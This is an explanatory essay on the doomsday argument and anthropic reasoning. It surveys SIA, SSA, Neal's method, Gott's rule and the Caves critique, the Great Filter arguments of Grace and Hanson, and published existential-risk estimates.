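Matthew Adelstein's 2024 paper *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* defends SIA by arguing that the alternatives are worse. It describes a nuclear device that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. Suppose a 47 would cause the early end in the running example, and any other number would lead to the late end. The ordinary chance of a 47 is 2%, but SSA without SIA raises it to about 95%. In a more extreme case, the same reasoning implies that people should expect a hundred royal flushes in a row because any other result would give humanity an unimaginably long future.

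Adelstein objects that the probability of a future chance event shouldn't depend on what would happen after it. SIA avoids this problem because the update from existing cancels the update from birth rank. But it can make us confident that an unlikely past event happened. Suppose a poker game a century ago would have created a vast number of people only if the players were dealt many royal flushes. Under SIA, we should conclude that they probably were. Adelstein accepts this because we often infer unlikely past events from what we see now, whereas a future event can't explain evidence we already have.

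Rejecting SIA can be presumptuous too. Suppose archaeologists found strong evidence that quadrillions of people just like us lived in prehistory. Someone who used SSA alone would have reason to reject the evidence, because so many earlier people would make our late position very unlikely. Adelstein also points out that nobody should be completely certain of SIA, so the presumptuous philosopher should still take experiments seriously.

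The claim that only SIA avoids these results is harder to defend. Adelstein argues that if you didn't know your rank and then learned that it was low, you would have to think a small total number of people more likely. Bostrom designed his shifting reference classes to avoid this step. Adelstein calls it "strangely parochial" to leave future people out of the reference class, but this criticism doesn't show that the choice of class is inconsistent.

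SIA also has unwelcome consequences, which Adelstein accepts. It favours theories on which every possible person exists. It can also support pessimism about humanity's future. Katja Grace has used it to argue that whatever prevents civilisations from spreading through space probably lies ahead of us.

### Someone with exactly your memories

Neal thinks SIA and SSA give the right answers when used together, but that neither has a convincing basis. His alternative, full non-indexical conditioning, uses all your evidence except the fact that you are the one who has it. For each hypothesis, you ask how probable it is, if the hypothesis is true, that someone, somewhere, has exactly your memories.

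One of Neal's examples shows why the details of what you know matter. Researchers recruit between 1 and 20 people for an experiment, with each number equally likely. Each person tosses a coin three times in a separate room, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you consider only that somebody got this sequence, your probability that there are 20 subjects rises from 5% to 6.9%. But you also know that somebody with your hair colour, your schooling and your opinion of rice pudding got it. Each extra subject adds the same tiny chance that such a person took part, so the probability rises to 9.5% instead. SIA gives the same answer.

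In the doomsday case, your memories include roughly when you were born. Only someone with a birth rank of about 117 billion could have them, and that person is equally likely to exist whether humanity ends early or late. If humanity ends late, 199.8 trillion more people will exist, but none of them could have your memories. The evidence therefore rules out any total number of humans below your rank, but doesn't change the relative odds of the remaining totals.

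Neal doesn't need a reference class, because he doesn't treat you as a draw from a group. Someone with your memories exists whether or not apes count as observers or descendants with computers in their brains count as human.

The method requires a universe of limited size. In a large enough universe, someone would almost certainly have your memories whatever theory was true, so you could infer nothing from their existence. You couldn't even learn from an ordinary experiment, which is the same problem Bostrom found with the narrowest reference class. The observable universe is far too small for this. Neal estimates that it could have held no more than about 10^42 observers, even on generous assumptions, while there are roughly 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of human memories. He at first sets aside universes large enough to cause the problem, because he thinks they would upset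 much else in our reasoning, including ethics.

### Putting the random draw back

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), Brendon Brewer, Geraint Lewis and Jesse Goodman start from Neal's method but reach the opposite conclusion, that their method supports the doomsday shift. They multiply two probabilities. The first is the probability that a person with your memories exists, which on its own would only rule out totals below your birth rank. The second is the probability that a random draw from all the observers who exist would pick that person. This second probability is one in 200 billion if humanity ends early and one in 200 trillion if it ends late, which restores the whole factor of 1,000.

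They add the draw because they think Neal's method lets us infer too much about life elsewhere from our own existence. They imagine Alice, who has spent her life in a cell. She has no idea, even to within many powers of ten, how likely life is to begin on a suitable planet or to produce conscious observers. With Neal's method, she could be 99.9% sure, from her existence alone, that life begins on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. With the random draw, she learns only that the chances aren't so small that the universe would probably have no observers.

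A random draw needs a reference class, but Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion if the class is large enough for the question. Drawing from *Homo sapiens* gives a factor of 1/N, where N is the total number in our species. Drawing from the whole genus *Homo* gives the same factor multiplied by our species' share of the genus. They treat this share as another unknown that the same evidence helps to estimate.

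The algebra is right, but our species' share of the reference class can depend on how long humanity lasts. Suppose that a trillion members of earlier *Homo* species came before us. Our species then makes up a sixth of the genus if we end early and more than 99% if we end late. Widening the class to the genus cuts the factor favouring an early end from 1,000 to 168, so the choice of class still affects the argument's strength.

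Neal also objected that the doomsday argument works equally well in reverse. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill everyone, and you are alone on South Georgia, on the far side of the world from the impact. The shock wave will reach you last, so you will be the last human to die. If a low birth rank is evidence that few people will come after you, then a low "death rank", counted back from the last death, is evidence that few came before you, and you should wonder whether the historical records and population figures are false.

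Brewer and colleagues accept the inference, but give three reasons why it needn't trouble us. A real survivor could hardly know that nobody else was alive, and her own survival would be some evidence that many people had survived. She would also know far more about past population than we know about the future, so the evidence from her rank would have little effect. Finally, like Bostrom on the Cro-Magnon, they say that any statistical method will mislead a few people. For example, someone who knew only that she was born in Monaco might think it probably had more births than the United States.

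Neal chose the island to avoid the first reply, since you can tell from its position that you will die last. The second reply is better, because we have plenty of evidence that billions of people lived before us. But it works only if that evidence is strong enough to outweigh the shift, and it won't satisfy someone who finds the inference itself absurd.

### Betting on the end

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks what you should do rather than what you should believe. He uses the ordinary probability of each outcome, without adjusting it for your existence or position. He assumes that people in the same situation with the same aims will make the same choice, and says they should make the one that best serves those aims.

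Suppose you can buy a ticket that pays £1 if humanity ends early, and the ordinary probability of this is 1%. If you want to maximise total welfare, a pound is worth the same to you however many people there are, so you should pay up to 1p. That means betting at the prior odds of 1 to 99.

If you want to maximise average welfare, you divide each gain or loss by the number of people who ever live. A pound gained in a population of 200 billion raises the average 1,000 times as much as a pound lost in a population of 200 trillion lowers it. So although you still think the early end has a 1% chance, you should accept odds of 1,000 to 99 and pay up to about 91p. Someone who accepted the doomsday argument and cared only about the money would pay the same.

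In Armstrong's own example, one ticket pays if humanity survives and another pays if an unrelated event with the same probability happens. Someone who values total welfare should be indifferent between them. In the running example, where survival has a 99% chance, someone who values average welfare should think the second ticket is worth about 11 times as much, because only that ticket can pay out when the population is small. Armstrong calls this a quirk of the person's preferences and concludes that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary probabilities warrant.

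He treats the presumptuous philosopher in the same way. In his version, the smaller universe contains one copy of the philosopher and the larger contains a trillion trillion. A philosopher who cares about all the copies equally and adds up their gains should bet heavily on the larger universe, because every copy there would win the same bet. One who cares only about himself should bet at even odds.

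Armstrong's theory can also handle some cases with infinitely many observers, where SIA and SSA break down. It doesn't assign a probability to an early end given your birth rank, because Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for such questions. Something like the reference-class problem remains, because people who value average welfare have to decide whose welfare to include, and Armstrong shows that their bets can change when they include more people.

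## What odds of human survival have been drawn from it?

The doomsday argument adjusts odds you already hold, so it can't produce a forecast on its own. The rule J. Richard Gott published in *Nature* in 1993 produces one from a thing's age alone.

### A random moment in a thing's life

Gott thought of the rule in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. As he recalled in *A grim reckoning* (1997), he hadn't come to see the Wall go up or come down, so he treated his visit as a random moment in its existence. That gave him a 50% chance of seeing it in the middle half of its life. At the start of that half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end its future would be a third as long as its past. He told a friend there was a 50% chance the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

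If every moment of a thing's life is equally likely to be the present, the fraction that has already passed is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The future will be at least Y times as long as the past if this fraction is no more than 1/(1 + Y), which has a probability of 1/(1 + Y). For a 95% forecast, Gott excludes the first and last fortieth of the thing's life, so the predicted future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past.

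Gott doesn't apply the rule when the timing of an observation is special. You can't use it at a friend's wedding, for example, because you are there to see the marriage begin.

In 1993 Gott took *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old and estimated that our species had between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), he compared this with a forecast based on other mammal species, which last two million years on average. If we are a typical mammal species, we have between 50,000 and 7.4 million years left. Gott found the similarity sobering and urged people to settle Mars soon. Human spaceflight was 45 years old, so by his rule it had an even chance of ending within another 45.

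### Counting births instead of years

*Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* (Bischoff, 2026), in *Scientific American*, explains a calculation that gives a much lower limit of 17,100 more years, with 95% confidence. If you are a random person in the order of births, there is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5%. In that case, if 117 billion people have been born so far, the total will be at most 20 times that, which leaves about 2.2 trillion births. At 130 million births a year, those would take 17,100 years.

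Bischoff's limit leaves out 5% at the early end, while Gott leaves out 2.5% at each end. The table applies both methods to both measures, again assuming 130 million births a year.

| Forecast | Counting years | Counting births |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of lasting at least | 200,000 years | 900 years |
| 95% range, leaving out 2.5% at each end | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 23 to 35,100 years |
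| 95% upper limit, leaving out the first 5% | 3.8 million years | 17,100 years |

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from population growth. The 117 billion births of the past 200,000 years average about 585,000 a year, and today's rate is more than 200 times that. At today's rate, there would be as many births in the next 900 years as in all of the past.

When the population changes this much, a random person doesn't live at a random time, because more people live in crowded centuries. Gott knew this, and he used births when he put our chance of colonising the whole Galaxy at about one in a billion. The doomsday argument also treats you as a random person, so the count by births follows from it. But the figure of 17,100 years assumes that the birth rate stays constant throughout. If the rate fell to its long-run average, the two columns would agree.

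### Plays, leaders and dogs

On 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared, Gott listed the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway and rang each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. By his 2007 report, 40 had closed, all within his 95% limits. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for 10 more, while *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663.

Gott also checked the 313 heads of state and government who were in power that day, assuming that none would stay in office past the age of 100. The rule's predictions were correct for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one still undecided. That is a success rate of 94.6% in the decided cases, close to the 95% he had predicted.

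These are real successes, but the physicist Carlton Caves argued in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that they tell us little about any single case. If every play ran for exactly 100 days and you visited all the theatres on an arbitrary day, you would find plays of every age, and Gott's limits would be right for about 95% of them. But the limits would give a two-day-old play at most 78 more days, when it was certain to run for 98 more. The 95% success rate applies to the whole sample, and once you know a play's age, you are no longer asking about a random member of that sample.

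Caves had offered Gott a bet on this in 1999. He listed 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked out the six that were over ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to bet $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, so the six bets would have earned Gott $3,000 on average. Caves would have won all six, but Gott declined, replying that the rule applied to a random dog from the full list.

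Nobody picked humanity out as an unusually old or young civilisation, so the bet doesn't show that the rule is wrong about us. But we can't check how well the rule works for other civilisations, because we don't know of any, and its record with plays and politicians is a poor substitute.

### What you believed before you knew the age

Caves's main objection is that once you know a thing's age, only your prior matters. A thing that lasts twice as long is twice as likely to be in progress when you look, but you are half as likely to find it at any particular age, so the two effects cancel. Learning the age only rules out shorter lifetimes, much as a birth rank under SIA only rules out smaller populations. Ignoring what you already know gives absurd results. For example, Gott's rule would give a healthy one-month-old baby a 2.5% chance of dying within a day.

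The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland defended the rule in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006). They imagine a visitor to a park full of geysers who has no idea how long geysers last. One has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years. The visitor would be surprised if the ten-year eruption stopped in the next few minutes, but not if the ten-minute one did.

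Monton and Kierland start with a prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the total lifetime, so a lifetime of one to two minutes is as likely as one of one to two years. They rule out lifetimes shorter than the present age and multiply the prior by 1/T, the relative chance of finding the geyser at that age. The result is proportional to 1/T², so the probability that T is more than 1 + Y times the present age is 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's rule. They defend the prior with a proof by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that it is the only one that gives the same numerical forecast whether the stopwatch counts minutes or years.

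Caves objected that this calculation ignores the fact that a long-lived geyser is more likely to be found in progress. Monton and Kierland replied that the prior can be limited to geysers that exist now, and that it then already includes this effect. Caves gets the same rule from a prior of 1/T² for all geysers, past and future, and he accepts it as the "best bet" when you can't identify any time scale. So the two sides mostly agree about when the rule works.

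In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) called the argument self-refuting, but in 2005 Monton added a note saying he now thought the argument was mostly right.

The claim that we know of no time scale for humanity is harder to defend. We know something about how long mammal species last and about the dangers we face, although, as Gott points out, we have no data on other intelligent species. He accepts that better evidence should replace his rule where we have it.

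The rule can make a pessimist more hopeful because it comes with its own prior. Someone who thinks our species has almost no chance of lasting one million years in total would have to raise that chance to 20%. Carter and Leslie's doomsday argument can't do this, because it starts with your own prior and always shifts it towards the smaller of the totals that are still possible.

### A risk of 0.2% a year

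*Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) revived the doomsday argument with a model of many civilisations of different sizes. The model gives each total number of humans N a probability proportional to 1/N², which is Gott's rule applied to births. Simpson assumed about 100 billion births so far, give or take a factor of three, and 140 million births a year from now on. This gives a 13% chance of extinction by 2100, or roughly 0.2% a year, and an even chance of lasting another 700 years.

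The yearly risk is mainly the number of people born in a year divided by the number born so far, with some allowance for uncertainty about the second figure. It isn't based on evidence about any danger. The risk falls as more people are born. If it stayed at 0.2%, we would have an even chance of dying out within about 350 years.

Simpson claims the forecast is the same under SIA. Suppose there are 200 trillion observers in the universe, either in 1,000 civilisations of 200 billion or in a single one of 200 trillion. SIA favours neither possibility, because the total is the same. But a thousand people have a birth rank of 117 billion in the first case and only one does in the second, so your rank favours small civilisations by 1,000 to 1.

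This depends on keeping the total number of observers fixed. If there is one civilisation in both cases, the totals differ and SIA cancels the shift as usual. Simpson allows the total to vary, but assumes that it doesn't depend on how large civilisations tend to grow. That is hard to accept, since the number of planets where life could begin presumably doesn't fall just because civilisations last longer. So Simpson has found a case in which SIA fails to cancel the shift, but hasn't shown that we are in such a case.

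### Is the Great Filter ahead of us?

SIA can also support a pessimistic argument. The space around us looks dead, so something must stop almost all lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space. Hanson calls this the Great Filter. It may be behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours hardly ever spread. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson calculated that we have less than a 1% chance of spreading visibly through space even if only a tenth of the filter, on a logarithmic scale, is still ahead of us.

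In 2010 Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* that most of the Great Filter is probably still ahead of us. Suppose there are a million planets, and two theories on which an average of one planet produces a civilisation that spreads. In the first theory the filter comes early, so only ten planets reach our stage, but each has a one in ten chance of spreading. In the second it comes late, so 1,000 planets reach our stage and each has a one in 1,000 chance. If the theories are equally likely, our chance of spreading is about 5%. But the second theory has 100 times as many people at our stage, so SIA makes it 100 times as likely as the first, and our chance falls to about 0.2%.

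In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace explains why SIA doesn't get around this argument as it does the ordinary one. The extra people in the example live on other planets at the same stage as ours, rather than being born after us, and each of those planets has its own person with our birth rank. Learning your rank therefore doesn't offset the shift.

Hanson had relied since 1998 on SIA to block the doomsday argument, but conceded in *Very Bad News* that Grace had shown how it could imply doom. Grace later argued in an honours thesis that SSA and Neal's method also imply that the future part of the filter is larger than we would otherwise think. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* summarises the thesis.

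Armstrong first accepted the argument and then objected to it in *SIA won't doom you*. He described two worlds with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilisations at our stage as the other. If all four worlds are equally likely, SIA gives the two worlds with more civilisations at our stage twice the weight of the other two, and the chance of a late filter stays at one half.

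Grace replied in the comments that the example compares large worlds with early filters to smaller worlds with late ones. For worlds of the same size, SIA still favours the late filter. This is a good reply, since there is no obvious reason to expect early filters in larger worlds.

Armstrong also objected that SIA favours theories on which many civilisations are at our stage now, whether or not many others reached it long ago and then failed. Perhaps life takes billions of years to get going everywhere, and the Galaxy has only recently filled with civilisations like ours. SIA also favours this theory, which involves no filter. Armstrong thought the theory very unlikely to begin with, and still expected SIA to make doom slightly more probable.

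SIA also favours theories on which some surviving civilisation simulates vast numbers of people like us, a complication that *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises. And a late filter doesn't have to mean extinction, since people could live on Earth for millions of years without ever settling the Galaxy.

### Are we too important?

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) starts from our apparent influence over the future instead of our birth rank. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit thought humanity was passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which it might spread to other planets and be much safer. If they were right, people alive now can affect whether humanity has a long future. Mogensen measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, for better or worse, that they could make to the value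 of human history. By this measure, we would be among the most important people who ever live.

Suppose that 10 billion people live during the dangerous period, and that there will be 100 billion people in all if humanity ends early or 100 trillion if it ends late. Those 10 billion make up 10% of humanity in the first case and 0.01% in the second. If you are a random human, you are therefore 1,000 times as likely to be one of them if humanity ends early. That would raise a 5% prior probability of an early end to 98%.

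Mogensen thinks the ordinary doomsday argument fails but that SIA doesn't defeat this one. He builds on Monton's point that you can use the ordinary argument without knowing your birth rank. You know that you are here now, in a place and time that exactly one person occupies on either hypothesis. Knowing this favours the early end by 1,000 to 1, which cancels the opposite shift from SIA. Your birth rank adds nothing, because being here already implies that you are among the first 100 billion people. Being here doesn't imply that you are important, so Mogensen counts your importance as new evidence. SIA can't cancel that evidence, because its shift has already been used up.

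But a fact can be irrelevant even if your other evidence doesn't imply it. If you are among the first 100 billion people, you have a 10% chance of being one of the 10 billion important ones whether humanity ends early or late, so learning that you are important shouldn't change the odds. SIA and SSA together give the same result, because both hypotheses have the same number of people this important. So on Mogensen's numbers, the new argument seems to add nothing to the old one.

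Mogensen also suggests a way to avoid the conclusion. Perhaps our efforts to prevent extinction make almost no difference, in which case we aren't especially important. He leans towards this view but isn't sure whether it would make reducing extinction risk a lower priority. Assuming instead that later generations will face the same danger as we do wouldn't help much, because at a risk of 15% per century, humanity would more likely than not be extinct within 450 years.

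### The published estimates

Most published estimates of existential risk come from judgements about particular dangers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk by 2100 at one in six, with artificial intelligence accounting for about 10 percentage points. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate in March 2026 was 5%, of which about 3 points came from AI. Neither figure includes a separate adjustment for birth rank, although some forecasters may have allowed for it in their own estimates.

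A full doomsday shift would raise both estimates above 98% if we assume that humanity will either die out by 2100, after about 127 billion births, or go on to reach 200 trillion. The shift would be much smaller if most of the probability were on futures of moderate length. *Apocalypse Now?* points out that its own 13% is not far below the 19% that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2008. The similarity only weakly supports either number, because Simpson's calculation uses no information about wars, diseases or machines.

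Some people who accept the shift don't expect it to matter much. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* keeps the factor of 1/N but describes it as "relatively modest" and easily outweighed by a strong prior. Unusually, Leslie raised his own published estimate of the risk because of the argument.
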